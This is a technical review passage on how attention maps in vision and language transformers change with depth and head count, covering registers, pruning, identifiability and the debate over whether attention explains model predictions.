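*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) measured entropy as well as distance, again in ViT-B models. In the supervised model, some heads in the lower layers are sharply focused, while most heads in the higher layers are broad. MoCo behaves similarly. SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden patches, has both focused and broad heads in every layer.

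Xie and colleagues then compared the heads within each layer. In the supervised model and MoCo, the differences between heads shrink with depth and almost disappear in the last three layers. In SimMIM, they remain large throughout. The supervised result conflicts with DeepViT, where heads in the same layer stayed different. The two groups measured similarity differently and used models of different width and depth, so it's unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

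Similar heads may also make the last layers less useful for other tasks. When Xie and colleagues removed some of the last layers from a supervised model before retraining it to locate body joints, its accuracy improved. However, the last layers of a classifier probably specialise in classification, which could explain the result on its own.

When attention distance is long, all patches might attend to one distant object, or each might attend to a different distant patch. To distinguish these cases, *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) measures the diversity of attention by taking each patch in turn as the query and recording which patches it attends to most. In the last layer, MAE's attention was more diverse than that of MoCo, DINO or DeiT. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that contrastive training makes attention maps in late layers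 nearly the same for every patch.

### Registers

DINO became popular partly because its class token's attention often outlines the main object. Its successor, DINOv2, is a stronger model, but its attention maps are messier, with very high weights on a few background patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to outlier tokens, whose vectors are about ten times as long as those of other tokens. These outliers make up 2.4% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model.

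The outliers appear around layer 15 of that model's 40, and only after a third of its training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest have the outliers. The sizes differ in width as well as depth, so this doesn't show that depth is responsible. The DINO model with clean attention maps in the comparison was also much smaller than the DINOv2 model with messy ones.

Outliers tend to occur in patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background. A classifier given a single outlier token identifies the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token. Outlier tokens contain less information about their own position and pixels than ordinary ones do. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture.

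This makes outliers different from the attention sinks of language models, which usually contribute little content. The two look more alike, though, in OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures and captions. Its outliers are visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, so heavy attention to them may have little effect.

Darcet and colleagues solve this by adding registers, extra tokens with learned starting vectors that the model discards at the end. The very long vectors then occur only in the registers and no longer in the patches. When the researchers trained DINOv2 with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 registers, a single one was enough to remove the visible spots. With four registers, a method that locates objects without labels found 55.4% of them on one benchmark, up from 35.3%. But OpenCLIP's score on the same test fell from 38.8% to 37.1%, so cleaner maps don't always help locate objects.

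*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) identifies a small set of neurons that create the outliers in several models. Editing the activity of these neurons in a trained model can imitate the effect of registers without retraining.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments on more models. It confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model. It did not confirm that outliers require a large model, since the base version of OpenCLIP has at least as many outliers as a much larger version.

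They also found that a bright spot in an attention map isn't always an outlier token. In DINOv2-L, the smallest of the three model sizes that Darcet and colleagues linked to outliers, a patch can dominate the map without having an unusually long vector. Both groups averaged the last layer's maps over all heads, so their plots don't show whether a spot comes from many heads or only a few.

### Comparing designs

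Swin, a widely used image transformer, limits each patch's attention to a small window, shifts the windows between layers and merges patches in deeper layers. Xie and colleagues measured attention distance in Swin-B and found much the same contrast as in ViT-B, with more local attention after training to predict hidden patches than after training on labels. The training objective therefore also affects attention distance in a model without full attention.

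Windows limit how diffuse an attention row can become. They also weaken the low-pass argument, which assumes that every token gives some weight to every other. If the windows never moved, repeated averaging would make tokens alike only within each window, but Swin's shifts let information pass between windows.

Baxevanakis and colleagues found outlier tokens in small versions of Swin and PVT. PVT shortens its lists of keys and values by merging neighbouring positions. In ordinary image transformers, outliers mostly occur in patches that resemble their neighbours. This pattern was weak in Swin and absent in PVT. None of these studies trained matched models with full and windowed attention at several depths, so they don't show whether windowed attention prevents attention maps in later layers from becoming alike.

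BERT and GPT-2 small are the most closely matched encoder and decoder among the models above, with the same numbers of layers and heads. But they differ in training text and objective as well as in the attention mask, so we can't attribute the differences in their later layers to the mask alone.

In many recent decoders, including Llama-3.2-1B, several heads share keys to save memory. These heads still have separate queries, so their maps can differ. Llama's entropy profile differs from that of OPT-1.3B, which doesn't share keys, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of sharing.

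| Architecture | What happens to maps with depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers with 12 to 32 layers | Later maps become broad and alike, in a growing share of layers | Zhou and colleagues varied only depth |
| ViT-B trained on labels or matching views | Later heads become broad and long-range | Xie and colleagues and Walmer and colleagues compared layers within models |
| ViT-B trained on hidden patches | Short-range and long-range heads remain in late layers | The same two studies |
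| Swin-B, with windowed attention | Distance depends on the training objective, as in ViT-B | Xie and colleagues compared layers within models |
| VGGT | In deep blocks, all tokens attend to nearly the same areas | Li and colleagues compared heatmaps |
| Language decoders | Entropy falls steadily in some models and rises and falls in others | Dangal and Shakya compared layers within models |

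## Do more heads give sharper maps or more redundant ones?

Adding heads can make attention maps sharper or more redundant, and small models trained on addition show both effects. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained one-layer decoders with two, three or four heads to add five-digit numbers. All three learned the task, apart from some rare sums. With two heads, one head seemed to handle several steps at once. With three, each head had its own attention pattern. With four, two heads had the same pattern and apparently split one step between them.

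### Addition with two, three and four heads

The model reads a sum such as 54321+77779= and writes the answer, 132100, from left to right. This order is awkward because carries come from the right. To write the hundreds digit, the model needs three facts:

- The hundreds digits, 3 and 7, add up to 10, which leaves 0.
- The tens digits, 2 and 7, add up to 9, so they carry only if something arrives from the units.
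- The units digits, 1 and 9, add up to 10, so something does arrive.

The hundreds digit is therefore 0 + 1 = 1. In the three-head model, one head attends to the two hundreds digits, one to the tens and one to the units. For the next answer digit, each head moves one place to the right, so its map shows two descending staircases, one through each number. The feed-forward network then combines the three results. Quirke and Barez think it stores an answer for each of the 60 possible combinations, but they did not test this.

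Removing the model's computation at one token at a time showed that only 6 of the 18 tokens mattered to the answer, those from the equals sign to the answer's second-to-last digit. The other 12 rows of each attention map may also show patterns, but the model doesn't use them.

To find out what each head does, Quirke and Barez replaced its output with its average. On sums without carries, removing the head that adds the current pair of digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7. (An appendix gives 4.7 for what seems to be the same test, with no explanation for the difference.) Removing either of the two carry heads raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence for the adding head's role, but sums without carries can't show what the carry heads do. Removing any of the three heads also raised the overall loss, which is better evidence for the carry heads. So is the finding that, for the middle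 digits, the head reading the nearest pair to the right mattered more than the head reading the pair beyond it, since a carry from two places away rarely changes the answer.

In the four-head model, two heads have staircase patterns that overlap perfectly, yet removing either head raised the loss, so neither is redundant. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream separately, so two heads with the same map can each supply part of one result. The paper reports no such test for the two-head model, so the claim that one head does several jobs rests on its map, which shows it attending to several pairs of digits.

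Three heads suit this task because most answer digits depend on three pairs of digits. With three heads, the model gets sums like 445+555 wrong because the thousands digit depends on four pairs, since the carry has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds. Nobody knows how many steps predicting text involves, so a designer can't choose the number of heads for a language model this way. Quirke and Barez also chose three heads because the maps were clearest, but their list of settings doesn't include the head dimension, so the comparison may reflect narrower heads as well as more of them. The model has only one layer, so the comparison doesn't show any effect of depth.

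### More heads at a fixed width

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, trained small language models with 4 to 16 heads per layer at a fixed width of 512. They measured how much the heads of a model differ as follows:

specialization = 1/(H(H − 1)) · Σ (1 − aᵢ·aⱼ / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖aⱼ‖)), summed over all i ≠ j

H is the number of heads, and aᵢ is the map of head i, averaged over many texts and written as one long list. The result is 0 if all heads have the same average map and 1 if no two average maps overlap.

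| Heads | 512 / heads | Specialization | Mean entropy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 85.3 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 42.7 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

With more heads, the maps became sharper and more distinct, and the model predicted text slightly better. If the entropies are in nats, the number of tokens a typical row covered fell from about 25 to about 8.

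However, sharpness and specialization partly measure the same thing. Two heads with attention rows (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) favour different tokens, but their specialization is only 0.14 because diffuse rows always overlap. If each head puts 0.97 of its attention on its top token instead, specialization rises to 0.98, even though the top tokens are the same as before. Averaging over texts can also hide differences between heads. A head that finds the object of a verb attends to a different position in each text, so its average map is blurred and may resemble the map of a head that does something quite different.

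The table also does not isolate the number of heads, because the head dimension falls from 128 to 32. The model is unusual too, in that it restricts how heads exchange information and keeps the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks in separate streams. Kerce and Fox did not repeat the comparison with a standard transformer, and their design affects specialization by itself. When they isolated the heads more strictly, one head picked the correct earlier mention of a person or thing 48.3% of the time. In a version with ordinary connections between heads, several heads shared this ability, each picking correctly 25% to 30% of the time.

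The losses are another reason for doubt. The six-head model has a loss of 2.84 here, but in another comparison Kerce and Fox report 2.48 for the same connections between heads, vocabulary size and number of passes through the data. They don't explain the difference. A third experiment, which removes one of the two streams, starts from 2.85, so the results may come from two batches of runs with different settings. The paper also describes those settings inconsistently. The main text gives 6 heads, a width of 516 and a learning rate of 0.0005, while the appendix gives 8 heads, a width of 512 and a learning rate of 0.0003. Neither width is divisible by all five head counts in the table.

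The unexplained gap of 0.36 is six times the improvement from 4 to 16 heads. The changes in specialization and entropy are much larger and perfectly regular, so they are harder to attribute to an accidental difference in settings. The small improvement in loss is at least plausible, because it resembles the one in Gu and colleagues' head-count experiment with standard transformers.

### The limit on narrow heads

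At a fixed model width, adding heads makes each head narrower, and a narrow head can't produce every attention map. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head can represent every attention map over n tokens only if its dimension is at least n. This is because the table of scores, QKᵀ, has a rank no higher than the head dimension, so when that dimension is below n, the rows can't all vary independently.

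With a head dimension of 1, the extreme case, each score is the product of two numbers. A token with a positive query gives its highest score to the token with the largest key, and a token with a negative query gives it to the token with the smallest key. Unless keys are tied, only two tokens can receive any token's highest score, however long the text, so a head this narrow can't produce the clean diagonal of a previous-token head.

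A dimension of 2 already removes that restriction. If the keys of 128 tokens lie evenly around a circle, a query can point at any one of them. But the neighbouring keys score almost as high, so a sharp map requires long vectors. To give the target 97 times the attention weight of each nearest neighbour, queries and keys would need a length of about 73. With a dimension of 128, every key can be at right angles to all the others, and a length of about 7 is enough. Narrow heads can therefore produce sharp maps that target any token, but they need larger query and key weights to do so.

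### Why one wide head isn't better

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives a reason to split a wide head even if each token needs to attend to only one other token. Suppose a model has to remember which of m items goes with which. If there are more items than the vectors have entries, the items' vectors overlap, and part of each item's signal leaks into the scores of others. The leakage grows with the number of items a head has to handle:

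noise ≈ (B / D) · √(d ln m)

Here B is the number of items one head handles, D is the width of the model and d is the head dimension. The correct target scores about d. For that score to stand out from the noise, d has to grow in proportion to (B/D)² ln m.

With 512 items and a width of 64, a single head has a B/D of 8, so it needs a dimension proportional to 64 ln m. If eight heads handle 64 items each, every head has a B/D of 1 and needs a dimension proportional to ln m, for a total of 8 ln m. Splitting the work therefore cuts the total dimension to an eighth. Adler points out that this holds for one way of building heads and doesn't prove that every single head is worse.

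Heads still can't be arbitrarily narrow. Adler's construction labels each target with a random string of d plus and minus ones. A string matched with itself scores d, while two unrelated strings typically score about √d by chance. With d = 64, those scores are 64 and about 8. With d = 4, they are 4 and about 2, so the head will soon pick a wrong target as more are added. The dimension needed grows with the logarithm of the number of targets, which is far less than the one dimension per token required by the low-rank limit. The two results are compatible because picking out one target is much easier than reproducing an arbitrary map.

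Adler tested this by training single attention layers with 1 to 64 heads and many different total dimensions. The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to m/D. At the smallest total dimension that solved each task, heads were 5 to 24 wide, with a median of 11. In another test, with 64 items, the layer had to retrieve a message from the right token. A single head failed at a width of 16 but did reasonably well at 32. With a small total dimension, it sometimes beat 16 very narrow heads, though 4 or 8 heads reached the lowest error. Unlike the comparisons at a fixed width, these experiments vary head count and head dimension separately, but they cover only one layer and simple tasks.

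The theory is about how much a layer can store, and an arrangement that stores more may be harder to interpret. In the construction, each head handles a number of items equal to the model's width, and the items are grouped arbitrarily. In a model of width 64, a head would hold 64 unrelated associations. Its attention map could be perfectly sharp on any given text, but no one could summarize what the head does in a sentence. Adding heads would reduce the number of items per head, but the items in each head would still be unrelated.

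### How heads come to differ during training

More heads seem to help a model find its attention patterns in the first place. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained transformers on two artificial tasks for which the correct map is known. In the linear map task, the model sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on whether the number of ones among three particular earlier bits is odd or even. In the cellular automata task, a row of coloured cells changes repeatedly, and each cell's next colour depends on a small window of cells. The model has to work out the rule from earlier rows.

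In a linear map model with eight heads, the loss fell in sudden steps, and at one of them two heads switched from nearly uniform attention to the three correct positions for one output bit. Maps can therefore sharpen because the model has learned something, but here too it took two heads to learn one row of the correct pattern.

Baherwani and colleagues then varied the number of heads in two ways. When they kept the head dimension at 4, 8 or 16 and added heads, the final loss fell on both tasks, though this also made the models larger. When they kept the width at 128 and divided it among 1 to 128 heads, many small heads again did best, up to a point. On the linear map task, even models with 128 heads of dimension 1 learned quickly. On cellular automata, models with the same division learned much more slowly and ended with a slightly higher loss, probably because such narrow heads can't carry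 enough information about the rule.

Heads with a dimension of 1 can solve the task because the linear map requires only 48 links between output bits and input bits, so each of the 128 heads has to cover very few of them. Depth did not substitute for heads on this task. Deeper models did worse, which Baherwani and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expressing one sparse pattern through several layers of attention.

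One hypothesis is that heads learn patterns independently, so having more heads raises the chance that at least one will learn a given pattern. If each head had a 10% chance of learning the pattern by a certain training step, the chance that at least one had learned it would be 57% with 8 independent heads and 81% with 16. The experiments behind this hypothesis measured how fast models learned, but not whether their heads learned independently.

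Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a simpler model, a single layer that has to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. The signal that marks this token has a constant part and parts that vary from sequence to sequence. All heads first learn the constant part together, and only later specialize in the varying parts, from the strongest to the weakest. In one simulation, heads had begun to learn the constant part by time 1 but didn't specialize until about time 10. If training stopped between those times, the heads would look redundant however many there were.

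Heads that have separated aren't necessarily easy to interpret either. With three varying parts and eight heads, the heads learned combinations of the parts, such as the first and second with a plus sign and the third with a minus sign, and no head represented a single part. Sagitova and colleagues also tried a softmax that normalises over all heads jointly, so that a confident head can outweigh the others. With this softmax, heads tended to learn one part each. Similarly, when the signals were images of handwritten digits, ordinary softmax heads each learned a blend of several digits, while jointly normalised heads learned recognisable ones.

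Surplus heads do harm in this model because it averages all heads equally. Suppose one of four heads puts all its weight on the right token out of five, and the other three spread theirs evenly. The right token then receives (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.4 of the average attention, and the other four tokens, which are noise, receive the rest. An ordinary softmax can't switch off the three useless heads. In language models, idle heads can use an attention sink, which this model lacks. Sagitova and colleagues also note that redundant heads do almost no harm in a related theoretical model of regression from examples.

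### How many heads can a model lose?

The best-known evidence for redundancy comes from removing heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off the 96 encoder heads of a trained translation model one at a time. Translation quality changed significantly for only 8 of them, and for 4 of those it improved. They also removed growing numbers of heads from across the whole model, starting with those they estimated to matter least. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell noticeably.

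Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads (79%) from another translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100. The last heads they removed mostly had functions that a person can describe, such as attending to a neighbouring token, following a grammatical relation or picking out rare words.

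The figures differ largely because only Voita and colleagues trained the model further as they removed heads. They gave each head a gate and penalized open gates, and the further training let the remaining heads take over work from the closed ones. Their 79% is therefore the share of heads the model can do without after adapting. Michel and colleagues left the remaining heads unchanged, so their 20% is the share a finished model can do without. The two groups also used different translation models, and the 79% covers only the encoder.

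Results from removing heads one at a time are also ambiguous. If two heads do the same thing, a model may lose either without harm but not both, so even if each of 88 heads can be removed individually, the model may still need some of them. Some heads may also be removable without being redundant. For example, removing a head that acts only on apostrophes, like the one Barbero and colleagues described in Gemma 7B, would have little effect on text without apostrophes.

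Pruning gives indirect evidence about how head count affects attention maps, because both groups pruned models that had been trained with all their heads. A model trained with ten heads from the start might distribute functions across its heads quite differently from one trained with 48 and then pruned to ten.

### Fewer, wider heads and differential attention

Merging narrow heads into fewer, wider ones isn't enough to remove redundancy. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained a standard Llama-style model and a version with half as many heads, each twice as wide. The heads in the second model were no more distinct from one another than those in the first. Because head count and head dimension changed together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

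Differential attention did reduce it. Each head computes two attention maps and subtracts one from the other:

output = (softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ · softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)) V

The model learns λ, which sets how much of the second map to subtract from the first. Suppose the first map gives "chase" the row 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, the second gives it 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, and λ is 0.5. The difference is 0.45, −0.05, 0.05, 0.05. The head now draws mainly on the first token and subtracts a little of the second.

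Differential attention usually uses half as many heads as a standard model, so Kong and colleagues needed the standard model with fewer, wider heads as a control. In a model with 0.4 billion parameters, the maps of different heads differed clearly more from one another under differential attention than in either standard model, and the heads contributed more evenly to the result.

Part of this gap may come from how Kong and colleagues measured it. They used the cosine between maps, much like Kerce and Fox, and a shared attention sink raises that cosine. If two heads both put 0.9 on the first token and the remaining 0.1 on different words, their rows still have a cosine of 0.99. Subtraction can cancel a component that both of a head's maps share, so heads could look more distinct without any change in the words they pick out. But Kong and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs and found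 less redundancy there too.

The maps from differential attention were less redundant than those from standard attention, but not sharper. Kong and colleagues computed entropy by ignoring the signs of the weights, some of which are negative, and rescaling each row to sum to 1. Differential attention had higher entropy than standard attention, so its weights were spread more widely, and outside the lowest layers, fewer of them were close to zero. The table of 4 to 16 heads would suggest the opposite, because maps there became sharper as they became more distinct. A reader of differential attention maps also has to keep track of signs, because a large negative weight means that a token matters a great deal.

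## Does a readable map show what the model used?

Even a sharp, distinctive map may not show what the model used. Brunner, Liu and colleagues gave two reasons in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). In deeper layers, each position represents a blend of tokens rather than its own word. And when a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, many different maps give the head exactly the same output.

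### How much of a word is left at its position

Brunner and colleagues tested whether a vector in BERT-base still identifies its word. For each layer, they trained a linear transformation to recover a token's input vector from its vector in that layer. They counted a token as identified if the result was closer to its own input vector than to that of any other token in the text. On 408 pairs of sentences, averaging 58 tokens, the transformation identified 93% of tokens in the last layer. Without any transformation, the vectors stayed close to their inputs up to layer 4, and the share of tokens identified then fell steadily.

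Most tokens therefore remain identifiable. However, the input vectors also encode position, so the transformation may partly recover where a token was rather than which word it was. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, because an earlier study found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

They also measured how much each input token contributes to a later vector. The contribution of input xᵢ to the vector eⱼ at position j is

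cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

This is how strongly eⱼ responds to a slight change in token i, as a share of its response to all tokens.

| Layer | Median contribution of a position's own token (%) | Positions where another token contributes more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 12 | 10.7 | 30 |

After one layer, the typical vector's own token accounts for less than a third of its sensitivity, and by the last layer for about a tenth. That is still six times an even share among 58 tokens, which would be 1.7%. The two results are compatible, because a vector can keep enough information about its own token to identify it among 58 candidates while responding mostly to the rest of the text.

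The rest comes mostly from nearby text. In every layer, a token's closest neighbours contribute more than distant tokens, although the distant tokens' share grows in later layers. A weight on "birds" in a late layer is therefore often a weight on "birds" and the words around it, so the map is less precise but still informative. The start token is an exception because it draws mainly on tokens around the boundary between the two sentences.

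In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, three of the same researchers, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), compared the maps directly with these contributions. They used 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens and computed what each head's output depends on. In 90% of heads, the maps had a correlation above 0.85 with the contributions of the vectors entering the layer. But their correlation with the contributions of the original input tokens was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

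A map can therefore accurately show which vectors a head attends to and still mislead readers about which input words contribute. In BERT, for example, heads in early layers attend mostly to earlier tokens, and heads in late layers mostly to later ones. But the vectors in late layers already contain much of the information from the text to the left, and the contributions of the input tokens are spread fairly evenly in both directions. Someone who saw only a late layer's map might wrongly conclude that the head draws mainly on the text to the right.

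Some familiar patterns also disappear. In heads with vertical stripes, which attend to the separator, the contributions come from the whole text. Pascual and colleagues infer that BERT stores general context at the separator and that these heads retrieve it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clark and colleagues' suspicion that attention to the separator does nothing. The contributions to a head's output always sum to 1, however small the output is, so they can't show whether the head retrieves much or almost nothing. Block patterns remain more visible in the contributions, at least up to layer 4.

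All these figures compare layers within one 12-layer model, so they don't isolate the effect of adding layers. Methods such as attention rollout are meant to correct for the mixing.

### When different maps give the same output

Suppose a head has dimension 1, and the values of three tokens are 0, 3 and 6. If a row of the map puts all its weight on the second token, the output is 3. If it splits its weight evenly between the first and third, the output is also 3. Later layers receive the same output from the head in both cases, although the two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens.

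Brunner and colleagues worked out how much freedom of this kind a head has. Let T be a table with one row per token, showing what the head would add to the residual stream if it put all its weight on that token. For a row of attention weights a, the output is aT. A change δ to the weights makes no difference to the output, and keeps the row a valid one, under three conditions:

- δT = 0, so the output stays the same.
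- The entries of δ sum to 0, so the weights still sum to 1.
- No weight becomes negative. Softmax weights are all above zero, so this holds for any small enough step.

With n tokens, δ has n entries. Each value vector has only d entries, where d is the head dimension, so T has rank at most d, and δT = 0 imposes at most d independent conditions. Requiring the entries of δ to sum to zero adds one more. The row can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output.

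For a model of width 768 and a text of 128 tokens, the numbers are as follows.

| Heads | Head dimension | Directions without effect, per row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | none guaranteed |
| 12 | 64 | at least 63 |
| 24 | 32 | at least 95 |

At a fixed width, adding heads therefore makes each map less determined. This is because each head's dimension shrinks, since 24 heads of dimension 128 in a wider model would again guarantee no such directions. The formula doesn't include depth. On long texts, the number of heads makes little difference. With 10,000 tokens, 12 heads leave at least 9,935 directions per row, and 24 heads leave at least 9,967.

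In a decoder, the mask leaves early rows with fewer tokens, so the number of independent ways to change the attention weights without changing the head's output differs from row to row. With a head dimension of 64, the first 65 rows aren't guaranteed to have any, however long the text is.

The formula counts directions but not how far a row can move along them. In the example, a row with all its weight on the token with value 0 has no alternative, because any weight on 3 or 6 would raise the output. A row with all its weight on one token has an alternative only if some mixture of the other tokens' values equals that token's value. Very sharp rows therefore tend to leave less room for alternatives than diffuse ones.

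### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the part of a map that has no effect on the output. They call what remains effective attention:

effective attention = A − (projection of A onto the directions with δT = 0)

For the values 0, 3 and 6, every attention row with an output of 3 has effective attention weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These weights give the right output (0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 3), but they sum to 0.6 rather than 1. We can't read effective attention weights as shares, because they don't always sum to 1 and in other cases some are negative.

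On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective attention in BERT differed more from ordinary attention as the passages grew longer. Effective attention lacked the peak in attention to separators in the middle layers, which supports Clark and colleagues' view that attention to separators has little effect there. It also lacked the sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. In a layer 4 head that Brunner and colleagues examined closely, effective attention also brought out a link between two distant parts of the text that refer to the same people, though they warn against concluding much from one example.

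On texts of up to 64 tokens, effective attention usually equals ordinary attention in BERT, because the heads have no directions without effect. Effective attention removes only weight that makes exactly no difference, so in these texts a separator with a tiny value vector keeps all its weight, even though it contributes as little as it would in a longer text.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective attention is no longer a probability distribution. It proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, which is meant to restore a probability distribution while still giving only one set of weights for each output.

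### Could the head have produced another map?

The derivation allows any row of positive weights that sum to 1, but a head has to compute its rows from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argue in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this rules out many of the alternatives, because they would need scores of a higher rank than the head dimension allows.

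The test used a one-layer encoder trained to classify film reviews, with eight heads of dimension 64. For each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens, the researchers constructed 1,000 random maps that gave the same output as the real one, then calculated the scores each map would require. Every score matrix had full rank, meaning its rank equalled the number of tokens. A head of dimension 64 can only produce scores of rank 64 or less, so it could not have produced any of these maps.

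This result is weaker than it sounds, because a random table almost always has full rank, so random sampling would miss the reachable alternatives even if there were many. Some probably exist. If we change all the keys slightly, each token's output changes too, but we can usually restore it by adjusting that token's query, because the query has as many entries as the output. This gives a different map with the same output. The limit on rank therefore rules out some alternatives but not all, and Bhardwaj and colleagues also conclude that the weights can still fail to be unique.

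One of their remedies is to make queries and keys narrower without changing the values. On the film reviews, reducing the key dimension from 64 to 1 raised accuracy from 80.3% to 88.4%, and most of the nine other datasets showed a similar trend. But a single layer that classifies whole texts may not need precise attention, so these results don't show that a language model could work with such narrow keys.

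Their other remedy is to make each value vector as wide as the model, 512 entries here, and add up the heads' outputs. In theory, this determines the weights for texts of up to 512 tokens. In the trained model, it worked up to about 380 tokens. They attribute the shortfall to words with related meanings having related vectors. Accuracy did not fall, though the wider value vectors also gave the model more parameters.

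### The dispute over attention as explanation

Well before most of this work on transformers, researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions. The best-known experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with a single layer of attention on top.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found substitute attention weights that differed greatly from those a trained model had computed but left its prediction unchanged. They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each word would alter the prediction. Brunner and colleagues describe the correlation between the two as weak to moderate. If a classifier calls a review positive with its attention on "wonderful", and would still do so with its attention on "the", the first map is a poor explanation of the prediction.

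In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero and recorded when the model's decision changed. Removing weights in an order based on gradients changed decisions sooner than removing the largest weights first. The largest weights are therefore not the best guide to what a decision depends on, though they may still be a rough one, since the test only compares two rankings.

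In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that substitute weights are easy to find, but replied that they do worse than the trained weights on a simple diagnostic task. The trained weights therefore contain something useful that the substitutes lack, even if both give the same prediction on a particular text. Kadem and Zheng instead take the paper to show that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

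Researchers disagree about what a substitute attention map must achieve before it counts against the original. Jain and Wallace required only that the prediction stay the same. In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter require more, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues require that a head could have computed the alternative map. I find the stricter standard more convincing for judging the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. But it doesn't defend the claim that the largest weight marks the most important word, because Serrano and Smith tested that claim without substitutes.

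These results only partly carry over to transformers. The mixing problem does, because a recurrent network also blends words before the attention layer. The substitution test carries over less well, because the recurrent models' predictions depended on a single attention layer, whereas BERT-base has 144 maps and a residual stream that bypasses all of them. Replacing one map may leave the prediction unchanged only because other heads compensate, but that redundancy also makes any single map a weaker explanation of the prediction.

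In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2019) manipulated transformers into producing different self-attention with very little loss of accuracy. This shows that someone can deliberately make attention maps misleading, but it doesn't show that they usually are.

Evidence from switching off heads is also mixed. In most tasks that Kovaleva and colleagues tested, the head that mattered most in each layer tended not to have an interpretable map. By contrast, most of the heads that survived Voita and colleagues' pruning were interpretable. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the results differ because the studies define importance differently, since Voita and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt. Those heads may no longer do what they did in the original model.

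### One task, many maps

Wen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training produces the attention map a person would expect. The task was to continue strings of nested brackets, such as "[", where the next closing bracket has to be "]". The obvious method is to keep a stack of open brackets and match the most recent one. A model using this method would have an easily readable map, with each position attending to the last unmatched open bracket.

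Every transformer in one study had two layers with one head each and was trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but their second-layer attention maps mostly did not look like a stack. The maps also changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the way the model encoded position. The number of layers and heads cannot explain these differences because it stayed the same.

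A model can even solve the task with uniform attention. Suppose the first layer has worked out each bracket's type and depth, and the second layer gives "[" the value vector u, "(" the vector w and ")" the vector −w. Averaging the three vectors cancels w and −w and leaves a multiple of u, from which the feed-forward network can read off the type of the unmatched bracket. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights to be uniform, the trained models were over 99% accurate. The uniform map is faithful, because the head does average everything, but it contains no information about the brackets.

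More generally, they proved that if the first layer passes on only bracket type and depth, a model can predict perfectly at every length only if the two brackets of each matched pair cancel each other out. Many different maps allow this balance, and rewarding it during training improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. But a person can't see balance in a map, because it also depends on the value vectors.

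To measure how much maps differ, Wen and colleagues trained each type of model from 40 random starting points and summed the squared differences between the maps' weights. On a string of 16 brackets, the average was 2.20 for models that encode position and 2.27 for models that don't, compared with 2.85 for random maps. They conclude that the learned maps differ greatly. But two sharp maps that disagreed in every row would differ by about 30, so a value near 2 could also come from sharp maps that agree in most rows. Their plots are better evidence of variety than this average.

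They also give a clear example of a readable map that misleads. They trained one-layer and four-layer transformers to copy a string of brackets unchanged. In some models, heads attended neatly to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. A model can solve this task without using attention because the residual stream already carries each token to the output.

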